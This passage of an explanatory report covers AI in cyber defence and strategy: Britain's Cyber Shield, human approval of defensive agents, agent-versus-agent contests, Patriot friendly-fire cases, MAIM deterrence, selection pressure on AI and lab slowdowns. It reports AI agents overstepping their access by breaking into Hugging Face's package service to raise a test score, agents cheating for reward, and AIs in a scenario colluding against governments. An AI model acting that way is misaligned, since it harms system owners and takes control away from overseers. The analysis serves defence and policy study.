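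Similar incidents came to light at other laboratories, and Nvidia's quarantine platform is one commercial response. Quarantining an agent generally means cutting it off from other systems while investigators find out what it did. Such a tool would have been more useful to OpenAI than to Hugging Face, because a company can quarantine only agents running on systems it controls.

Quarantining the first agents to misbehave might not have been enough for OpenAI either. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared package service, and used them to regain administrator access to it. Defenders have to stop an agent and also remove what it leaves behind, or the next agent can continue its work.

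The intrusion is less informative about an AI trying to survive or defeat its opponents, because these agents were trying to get a better test score. METR's investigators found few signs that the agents were trying to hide from people, and a Hugging Face investigator told Fortune (2026) that the attacker hadn't been trying to break things. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, some of the remaining ones decided to wait for service to return, and one posted a note to the others that a credential had stopped working.

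An attacker with the same access and more hostile aims could have tried to alter the models that other companies download from Hugging Face, or to copy itself to computers that neither company could search. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but the lack of tampering may have depended as much on what the agents were trying to do as on Hugging Face's defences.

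## Britain's Cyber Shield: automated defence and human approval

Hugging Face used AI to work out what the intruders had done, but its staff made the repairs. Britain wants AI agents to do both jobs for the whole country. On 7 July 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that helps protect British networks, published plans for a system called Cyber Shield. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure, and "blue" agents would repair those weaknesses and contain intruders. Eleven weeks later a senior NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

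### The plan

The NCSC's main reason is speed. Attackers with AI can already cut the time they need to study a target and find flaws from weeks to minutes, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* lists six things the system would need:

- agents reliable enough for their owners to trust them with significant changes to live systems, and able to explain what they do
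- secure ways for agents to cooperate, whether they work for one organisation or for the country
- automated methods of finding flaws and dealing with them
- a way to share what one organisation's agents learn with the others
- scans of important British internet addresses, to measure the country's exposure
- rapid national measures, such as blocking a website known to be malicious

The scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC plans to begin with network defenders in government and critical industries and expand if the tests go well, but it gave no timetable. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the government could not build or run the system alone, and invited AI companies, universities and infrastructure operators to help.

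The agency is also asking for research. Chismon said in September that it would soon publish an agenda called "AI for Cyber Defence", and in October the NCSC added a chapter on AI to its research problem book. Its annual review that month described the project as a programme to build "agentic detection, analysis and response" (NCSC, *Cyber Shield*, 2026). Haigh's tone became more urgent in December, when he wrote in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that progress in AI had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

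Each agent would work under the authority of whoever owns the network, but the plan also calls for agents that can run national operations on Britain's behalf. The owner's instructions could conflict with the government's. During an attack, the government might want every hospital to cut its connection to a compromised supplier, while one hospital needs that supplier's software to read its scans. Somebody has to decide in advance whose instructions the hospital's agent will follow. The NCSC also calls the system "sovereign", yet hopes to build it with leading AI companies, most of which are American. Hugging Face's experience with guardrails suggests that Britain should find out before an attack whether those companies' models would help.

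### What practitioners doubt

Most of the specialists Computer Weekly interviewed welcomed the idea but questioned whether organisations could use it. They work for companies that sell security products, but their doubts are specific. Michael Adjej of Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would keep defence from running at machine speed, however capable the agents were. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on a national scanner's findings. Project Glasswing had the same problem, because it found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them.

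Michael Jepson, who runs authorised practice attacks at CybaVerse, said that organisations more often fall to weak passwords and badly configured systems than to sophisticated AI attacks. AI attackers use the same openings. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, and *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Better passwords would therefore help against both human and AI intruders, and organisations can introduce them without waiting for Cyber Shield.

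### Why attack is easier to automate

In NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon opens with a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that the problems of attack are always technical and those of defence are always political. An attacker can find out whether an exploit works by running it, so an AI agent can try a thousand variations and keep whichever succeeds. Defenders get no such signal, because a month without a break-in may mean that the new firewall rule kept attackers out or that nobody tried.

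Mistakes can also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. By Martin's account, Chismon wrote that an attack that goes wrong may simply fail, whereas defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A patch can disable the connection that staff use to work from home, and a firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders. Chismon added that to some company directors, a botched defence would look much like an attack, "except that the board can’t shout at an attacker over the phone". He concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

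The political half of the maxim is about money and blame. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026), a technology adviser to small businesses gives examples such as finding the budget to replace an old server, or getting permission to interrupt a service for patching. An AI product can't do either, but a company director can often do both in an afternoon.

Attackers can't always fail and try again, though. A spy who wants to stay inside a ministry for years has to avoid detection, and one clumsy move can end the operation. Cyber Shield's pairing of agents could also give defenders part of the signal they lack. After a blue agent patches a copy of a system, a red agent can try the original attack on it again. If the attack fails, the patch has probably worked. But this test doesn't show whether the hospital can still print prescriptions, and defenders can test only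 the functions that somebody has thought to list.

### Five tests applied to two actions

Chismon still wants defenders to use AI. He recommends starting with low-risk work, such as summarising threat intelligence for human analysts, and judging riskier uses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table applies those criteria, in their ordinary sense, to two actions a blue agent might propose after detecting an intruder.

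| Test | Isolating one office laptop | Changing a hospital's firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the action touch? | One machine and its user | Every department that sends data through the firewall |
| Impact: what happens if it is a mistake? | Someone loses an hour's work | Staff may lose access to records or test results |
| Criticality: how important is the system? | Usually low | Very high, since patients depend on it |
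| Predictability: can anyone foresee the effects? | Yes, the laptop goes offline | Only partly, because old equipment may use connections that nobody has recorded |
| Reversibility: can someone undo it? | Yes, by reconnecting the laptop | The rule, yes, but not the harm from delayed treatment |

An agent could reasonably isolate the laptop by itself and tell someone afterwards, while the firewall change needs a person's approval. The right choice could differ if the laptop belongs to the only engineer who can restore the network, or if the firewall change only blocks a single hostile address, which may be harmless.

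All five tests concern the danger of acting, and waiting can be dangerous too. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is real, *C* the cost of acting on a false alarm, and *H* the extra damage that a real intruder would do while the agent waits for approval. Acting immediately costs (1 − *p*) × *C* on average, and waiting costs *p* × *H*, so the agent should act without approval when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

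Suppose wrongly isolating the laptop costs £200, and leaving an intruder on it until someone answers the telephone costs £20,000. The agent should isolate the laptop even if the alarm has a 1 per cent chance of being real. If a mistaken firewall change costs the hospital £1 million and delay costs £500,000, the agent should wait unless it is at least 67 per cent sure the alarm is real. A faster attacker raises *H*, the cost of delay, and so lowers both thresholds, which is why the NCSC wants automation despite its dangers.

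Small actions can also add up. An agent that isolates one laptop at a time may isolate 5,000 in a morning, with each decision passing the tests. An attacker who knows the rule could deliberately set off false alarms to make the agent shut the organisation down. A simple precaution is to limit the total, for example to 20 laptops an hour, and require the agent to ask for human approval before going over it.

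### Twenty-three contests between AI agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured how often AI defenders harm the systems they protect. They ran 23 contests on Hack The Box, a site where people practise hacking. In each 15-minute contest, two teams received identical vulnerable computers. Each team had one AI agent to attack the other side's computer and another to defend its own, all running on Claude Sonnet 4. Teams earned points for capturing hidden files and for keeping their own services running.

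Across the 46 team entries, defenders patched at least one flaw nearly twice as often as attackers broke in. The researchers then tightened their definition of a successful defence twice, first requiring that the team's services had stayed up throughout, then also requiring that nobody had broken in.

| What counts as success | Teams that succeeded, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: getting into the other computer | 13 | 28.3% |
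| Defence: patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patching, with services always available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: patching, with services always available and no intrusion | 7 | 15.2% |

The defenders' advantage on the first measure of defence was unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.019, where *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal). The advantage disappeared when services also had to stay up. Agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, including those for remote login, and people sometimes had to redirect the agents.

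In the individual contests, 11 of the 25 teams that patched something kept full availability (44 per cent), compared with 14 of the 21 that patched nothing (67 per cent). The sample is too small to rule out chance, but the result fits Chismon's warning that defensive actions can cause the disruption they are meant to prevent. In 10 of the 11 contests that had a winner, the teams tied on attack points, so the team whose services stayed up more won.

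These results don't prove that attack and defence are equally hard. With so few contests, the true gap between the rates of break-ins and of patching without downtime could be anywhere from 14 percentage points in the defenders' favour to 22 in the attackers'. The strictest measure also counts a team as failing if it patched nothing, even when no attacker got in. Defenders started with full administrative access, while attackers started with only a network address and had little time for a long attack. The lead researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Claude Sonnet 4 is now far behind the best models.

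The company's next study, *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), used stronger models and larger networks. It first tested an AI attacker on undefended practice networks and then added AI defenders. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines when they were undefended and none when a defender was present. In a business network, the defender cut the number of captured machines by 45 per cent and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier pace.

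A smaller model defending the same business network detected the attacker ten times faster than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Its speed did not help, because it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. The study measured success by captured files or machines, so a defender that switched off every computer would get a perfect score. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can stop an attacker, but weaker evidence that people could have kept working meanwhile.

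### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Requiring a person's approval seems the obvious way to keep AI defenders from breaking things. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* summarises the NCSC's interim guidance on agents, which distinguishes three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody reviews the actions.

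Crews of the American Patriot air-defence system can either approve each launch or let the system fire unless they stop it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to base as a missile that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic identification request, but the aircraft did not respond. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

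The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found that the crew were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The computer's definition of a hostile missile was also broader than the threat from Iraq required. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace around them.

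On 2 April another battery mistook an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an order went out to make the launchers ready. The people involved thought they were preparing for a decision to fire, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

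A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board reported in 2005 that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles, while the allies flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 batteries. With millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, even a very rare error was likely to happen. The task force wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

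A national network of agents would face similar odds. If Cyber Shield watched a million machines and each set off one false alarm every three years, the agents would have to deal with about 900 false alarms a day. The comparison is limited because disconnecting a laptop, unlike launching a missile, can be reversed. But in the Tornado case, a person approved the launch using information from the computer that had made the error. An official who approves a blue agent's request after reading only the agent's summary is in the same position. Approval adds much more protection if the official can check another source, for example by phoning the ward that uses the server.

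### Approval at machine speed

Suppose a blue agent makes one request every ten seconds and is right 99 per cent of the time. A reviewer who approves everything will also be right 99 per cent of the time, and supervisors will struggle to tell that person from a careful reviewer. If a careful reviewer catches half the wrong requests and mistakenly blocks 1 per cent of the right ones, then out of 10,000 requests they stop 50 mistakes and block 99 useful actions. That trade-off is worthwhile if the mistakes would close a hospital, but not if they would disconnect laptops for an hour.

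Ten seconds is also too short to investigate a request. If the agent has to ask about only one request in a hundred, the reviewer gets nearly 17 minutes for each, which is enough to look at the evidence and phone someone. Human approval can therefore provide real control if people reserve it for a few important actions that can wait. Having a person approve every request at machine speed does little more than identify who is responsible for the decision.

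When a response must happen too fast for human approval, people have to exercise control beforehand. They can set limits, such as which systems an agent may touch, how many machines it may isolate and what it must never do. They can also authorise particular responses in advance, much as a hospital lets nurses give certain drugs without calling a doctor. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to decide before deployment who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it and who can stop it. The agency considers an agent unready for use if nobody can understand, monitor or contain its actions. Turner reports that it suggests running agents first during office hours, when more people are watching, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have been shown to work. Attackers prefer nights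 and weekends, so this approach temporarily leaves a gap in the defence.

An agent is harder to stop safely when it is defending a network. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" immediately. OpenAI is working towards autonomous shutdown for its own tests, where stopping usually causes only a delay. But switching off a defensive agent during an attack may leave the intruder free or the firewall half changed. Whoever sets the agent's limits also has to decide what the network should do when the agent stops. People need enough practice to take over, and they could lose that skill if agents do the work for years.

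Somebody must still answer for the results, and Chismon wants it to be the person who weighed the action. That is fair if the person had the time and information to refuse it. Otherwise the reviewer becomes what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", a human who absorbs the blame for a system that nobody could really control. For automatic actions, it makes more sense to hold the executives or officials responsible for the limits they chose, since they had months to think about those limits.

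That becomes harder when an action crosses a border. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* points out that an automated defence may block or reroute traffic and affect another country, and that international rules on cyber operations assume a person intended the effect. A British AI agent could cut off a server in Rotterdam before anyone in London knew there was an attack, and the Dutch government would still want to know who decided to do it.

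## Deterrence between states: is defensive AI stable in an arms race?

The Dutch government would worry far more about a neighbour whose AI could cut off every server in the Netherlands. The neighbour might sincerely promise to use this power only against rogue AI, but a later government could break the promise. An AI that could neutralise every hostile system in the world could probably also disable the computers behind a rival's army, banks and power stations. Other states therefore have a reason to stop such a defence before it is complete.

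### Missile defence as a precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute over missile defence. Each deterred the other from a nuclear attack by keeping enough weapons to retaliate. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one builds a shield that stops 90 per cent of incoming warheads. A full attack would still get 100 through, enough to destroy the country. But if the shield's owner strikes first and destroys 900 of its rival's warheads, the rival can fire back only 100, and about ten get through. The shield is most useful if its owner attacks first, so the rival has good reason to fear it.

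In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted American pressure to limit missile defences, which he thought would save lives. In 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each side 200 interceptors at two sites. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced research on a national shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, and acknowledged that defences combined with offensive weapons could look aggressive. He later offered to share the technology, but Mikhail Gorbachev didn't believe him. Their 1986 summit in Reykjavik broke down over whether the United States could test the shield outside the laboratory.

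Defensive AI can be more threatening than a missile shield. An interceptor can only hit things in flight, whereas a program that hunts rogue AI through foreign networks can also break into a foreign ministry. Defensive AI is also harder to verify, because satellite images can show how many launchers and radars a state has, but not whether a data centre is being used to repair software or prepare an attack.

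Some defensive AI threatens nobody, though. A country that repairs its browsers and filters the air in its schools leaves its rivals' weapons as effective as before, and it can give the repairs away. The comparison with missile defence fits Vermeer's hunter-killer AI much better than Project Glasswing, although a secret list of unrepaired flaws could also be used as a weapon.

AI may never give any country a perfect defense against nuclear attack. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or stop all its missiles. That power could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or disconnect its command systems from networks, and an attacker could never test its plan under real conditions.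 But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government might therefore attack a rival to stop it from completing a defense, even if that defense would never have worked.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) used this Cold War history to propose a form of deterrence for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it can dominate them if it keeps control of the system and puts everyone in danger if it loses control. They expect rivals to sabotage the project for this reason, and a state that foresees the sabotage has less reason to start.

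They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A threatened state could escalate in steps:

1. Its spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage the rival's training data or models.
3. It openly attacks the project's computers, cooling or electricity supply.
4. It bombs or otherwise physically destroys data centres.
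5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Escalating one step at a time gives the rival several chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a milder measure is enough. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments discuss these steps in advance, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also recommends building large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people.

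Like the 1972 treaty, MAIM requires each side to remain vulnerable. It makes no exception for a state building superintelligence to protect the world from rogue AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that Russia, for example, would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully. By that reasoning, proving that the system is aligned would not help either, because it would be aligned with Americans.

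### A payoff table

The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration, and higher is better. Two states each choose whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. In the last column, a state that holds back will sabotage a rival that races, and the sabotage works nine times in ten. When it works, the racer gets 1 and the other state gets 2.

| What the two states do | Without sabotage | With credible sabotage |
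|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, one holds back | Racer 4, other 0 | Racer 1.3, other 1.8 |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |

Without sabotage, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and get a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. Sabotage reverses this, so that holding back is always better. If sabotage works only 40 per cent of the time, each state does better by doing what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to hold back. If it works less than one-third of the time, the threat is too weak and racing is always better.

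The last column also assumes that sabotage never starts a war. If a war would be worth −10 to each side, and the state that held back gets 0 by doing nothing, sabotage is worth the risk only when the chance of war is below about 15 per cent. A racer that can convince its rival the chance is higher can ignore the threat of sabotage.

### What each side must be able to see

Deterrence depends on states being able to tell whether a rival is racing or holding back. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that they monitor chips, computing power, data centres and what leading scientists are doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), objects that new algorithms and more efficient use of data may matter just as much and are hard for spies to measure. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1,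 a model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold adds that states would have to watch many separate laboratories, and that a spy who can check a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

Missed races and false alarms both weaken deterrence. Suppose that, in the illustration, spies detect only 60 per cent of races. A state that races against a restrained rival then gets 2.38 on average, which is still worse than the 3 it gets by holding back. But if the spies also mistake restraint for racing 40 per cent of the time, holding back is worth only 2.28, because the rival may sabotage the state anyway, and racing becomes slightly better. More spying could therefore weaken deterrence if it produces many false alarms.

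Inspections would produce fewer false alarms, and Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, calls this argument circular. A state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat, but can get them only if the threat already works. MIRI suggests that the state might have to threaten something else first, which would be closer to blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with ordinary espionage and develop into verification, because rivals would rather watch each other than race blindly.

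The White House has taken a small step in that direction by moving to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The hotline could help the two governments tell an accident from an attack, but a state planning to race in secret wouldn't report its plans.

### Red lines, delays and war

Hendrycks proposes treating an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs research and build better AIs without human help, as a red line that should trigger sabotage. MIRI objects that this is about as late as anyone could react. Developers also approach the line gradually, so a state could automate one more task each month without giving its rivals a clear reason to attack. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, likewise describes AI's role in improving AI as a spectrum, from writing routine code to building a successor with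 no human involved. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports a finding by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI's help. A foreign government would have struggled to name a day in that year when Anthropic crossed a line.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without exact red lines. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested the limit. But a violation is harder to detect in AI development than in an attack that causes a blackout, because a laboratory can hand over its research to AI without anyone outside noticing.

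Critics and supporters also disagree about how long a recursion would take. If it took days or weeks, as MIRI thinks possible, a rival might have no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections run from months to years. If it happened faster than that, governments would be tempted to let software decide when to attack, as the Patriot crews did, and a mistake could do far more harm than the loss of two aircraft.

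Sabotage may also only slow a project down. Stuxnet probably damaged just 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI, and developers who find that someone has corrupted a model can return to an earlier copy. In the planning games that MIRI's analyst has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both kept advancing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that states might spread training across many sites or hide it underground. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily, and that protecting them would take money and time away from research. They also think that a state that keeps racing through several rounds of sabotage reveals its intentions, which would justify a stronger response.

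That stronger response might lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American domination than nuclear war, in which case its threats would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another with or without a doctrine, and that agreed steps at least make the process more predictable.

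Hendrycks and Khoja are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the temptation to sabotage. But a government that has publicly promised to sabotage a dangerous project will find it harder to do nothing after an ambiguous warning. They also say that deterrence works even if nobody can identify the saboteur, since the project fails either way. But the victim will still look for someone to blame, and in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, the officials' response depended heavily on whom they suspected.

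*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, doesn't expect it to last as long as nuclear deterrence has. MAIM is meant to delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify. This goal is more modest than the Cold War comparison suggests, and a threat that only delays a race could still achieve it.

### Does competition select for selfish AI?

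Two years before proposing MAIM, Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would gradually change the AI systems themselves. He noted that natural selection needs only three conditions and that AI meets them all: systems differ from one another, new versions keep many features of earlier ones, and some versions spread more than others because companies and armies copy whatever helps them win. Hendrycks expected the winners to include systems that deceive people, gather power and put their own survival first, since such behaviour can help a system spread even if nobody wants it.

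Developers' choices resemble breeding more than natural selection. A farmer can refuse to breed from an aggressive bull, and a company can withdraw or retrain a model that lies. Customers also generally prefer an assistant that does as they ask. This makes Hendrycks's conclusion less certain than the biology suggests.

But breeders get what they select for, which may not be what they want. Farmers who chose the fastest-growing chickens ended up with birds that had trouble walking. OpenAI rewarded agents for high scores, and some learned to cheat elaborately. Competition also limits how selective a company can be, because if it rejects a profitable but slightly dishonest model, it may lose customers to a competitor that accepts one.

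A simple calculation shows how much checking it takes to reverse this kind of selection. Suppose that with each new generation of models, a ruthless version gains users faster than an honest one by a fraction *a*, and that a share *g* of its users catch it misbehaving and drop it. It loses ground to the honest version if

(1 + *a*) × (1 − *g*) < 1

A model that gains 5 per cent more users by being ruthless loses that advantage if about 5 per cent of its users catch it and leave, while one that doubles its users loses the advantage only if half of them do. Small advantages are therefore fairly easy to counter, as long as people can detect the misconduct. But the same process favours models that hide it better, which reduces *g*. A military may also keep a ruthless system after discovering what it does, if it believes its enemy has one too.

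### Who restrains the Leviathan?

Hendrycks suggested several remedies, including better-designed motives for AI and limits on what it may do. The most ambitious was an "AI Leviathan", a group of cooperating AIs that would restrain any AI that turned against the rest. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who argued that people should accept a powerful sovereign to escape a war of all against all. Hendrycks's version would discourage selfish behaviour, because a selfish AI would gain little if all the others combined to stop it.

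This is defensive AI on the largest scale, and it has the same problem as a missile shield. Beijing would see a Leviathan made of American systems as an American weapon. If each country built its own, nobody could restrain either one. Both governments would have to trust the design of a shared one. In AI 2027, two governments accept a shared AI of this kind, and it carries out a bargain that the AIs have made against the governments' interests.

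Dividing power among the members helps only to a degree. Suppose the Leviathan consists of ten AIs and any seven can agree to disable another system. Seven disloyal members could then abuse this power, while four could block a legitimate defence. If the designers lower the requirement to four votes, four disloyal members could abuse the power, while it would take seven to block a defence. The two numbers always add up to eleven, so making one kind of failure harder makes the other easier.

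People could keep the final say by controlling the Leviathan's electricity and chips, but that control would be only as strong as their willingness to switch the Leviathan off during a crisis. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection, propose a less powerful enforcer that humans would run. Their "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and would bar companies that refused to comply from profitable markets. Exclusion won't stop a rogue AI, but it gives companies a reason to cooperate without creating a system that could overpower everyone.

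### Can a leading company spend its lead on safety?

Companies face a similar choice between racing and holding back. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Sam Altman said that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

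A company that is ahead could use part of its lead to make its models safer. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had done this by postponing its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks matters because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If Anthropic leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up half its lead.

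Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every leading company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

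| Measure | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait (60 to 90 days in the first two estimates) | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The estimates assume that the waiting periods apply for as long as AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. Even then, the delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but that is much more time than any of these measures would provide.

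Amodei and Lifland draw different conclusions from the competition. Amodei thinks stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. He also expects well-directed AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He therefore wants to slow down without stopping, under rules that bind Anthropic's American competitors too. Lifland welcomes that slowdown but thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. His group would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. They would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing.

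A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gave a numerical version of Amodei's reasoning. If things have an 80 per cent chance of going well when Anthropic leads and only 60 per cent when a rival does, Anthropic would lower the chance of a good outcome by stopping alone. The argument depends on Anthropic being that much safer, and companies usually judge themselves favourably. It also leaves out how Anthropic affects the pace of other developers. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the whole field, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a company that races to set a good example encourages others to race too.

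Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, so slowing down did not obviously hurt it with investors. The delay could still worry a foreign government, because stronger protection for the model's weights keeps out not only criminals but also foreign intelligence services, which are supposed to be able to get in under MAIM.

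## Gradual disempowerment: losing influence even if the defence holds

People could lose their influence over the future even if governments avoid a war over AI, developers take the time they need, and loyal AI systems defeat every hostile one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to function. As AI takes over the work, these institutions could keep running while responding less and less to what people want. This could happen without an AI rebellion or a coup, simply because companies, officials and consumers keep choosing whatever works better for them at the time.

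People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also have influence without trying, because an institution that needs their labour has to keep them healthy, trained and willing to cooperate. A mining company that depends on 500 miners has a reason to keep the town's clinic open, even if its owners care only about profit. If robots do the mining, the clinic depends on the owners' generosity or on somebody making them pay for it. "Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) argues that this unintended influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has lived in a society without it.

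### The economy

In the United States, household spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century. Most production is therefore work that people do for other people. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. AI might be able to do those tasks too, in which case wages would no longer pay for most household spending, and companies would produce for whoever had the money instead.

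Competition pushes each company to replace workers with AI. A new employee needs years of training, while a company can copy a trained AI for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to follow minimum wage and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. Students and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, so fewer people have those skills and companies need the AI more. Kulveit and colleagues adapt a simple model of this from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In the model, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before AI has taken over the last tasks, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

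People could grow richer and still lose influence. If household spending starts at 70 per cent of the economy and doubles while the economy grows twentyfold, its share falls to 7 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people can't afford necessities even though the economy is enormous.

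### Culture

Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that help a community tend to spread with it, and those that ruin their followers tend to disappear with them. Harmful ideologies still arise, but this has limited how much damage they could do before running out of supporters. An ideology that AI systems write, recommend and repeat to one another would not have that limit.

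In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and those texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1, would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. This did little harm, but the personality spread partly because AI systems could easily reproduce it.

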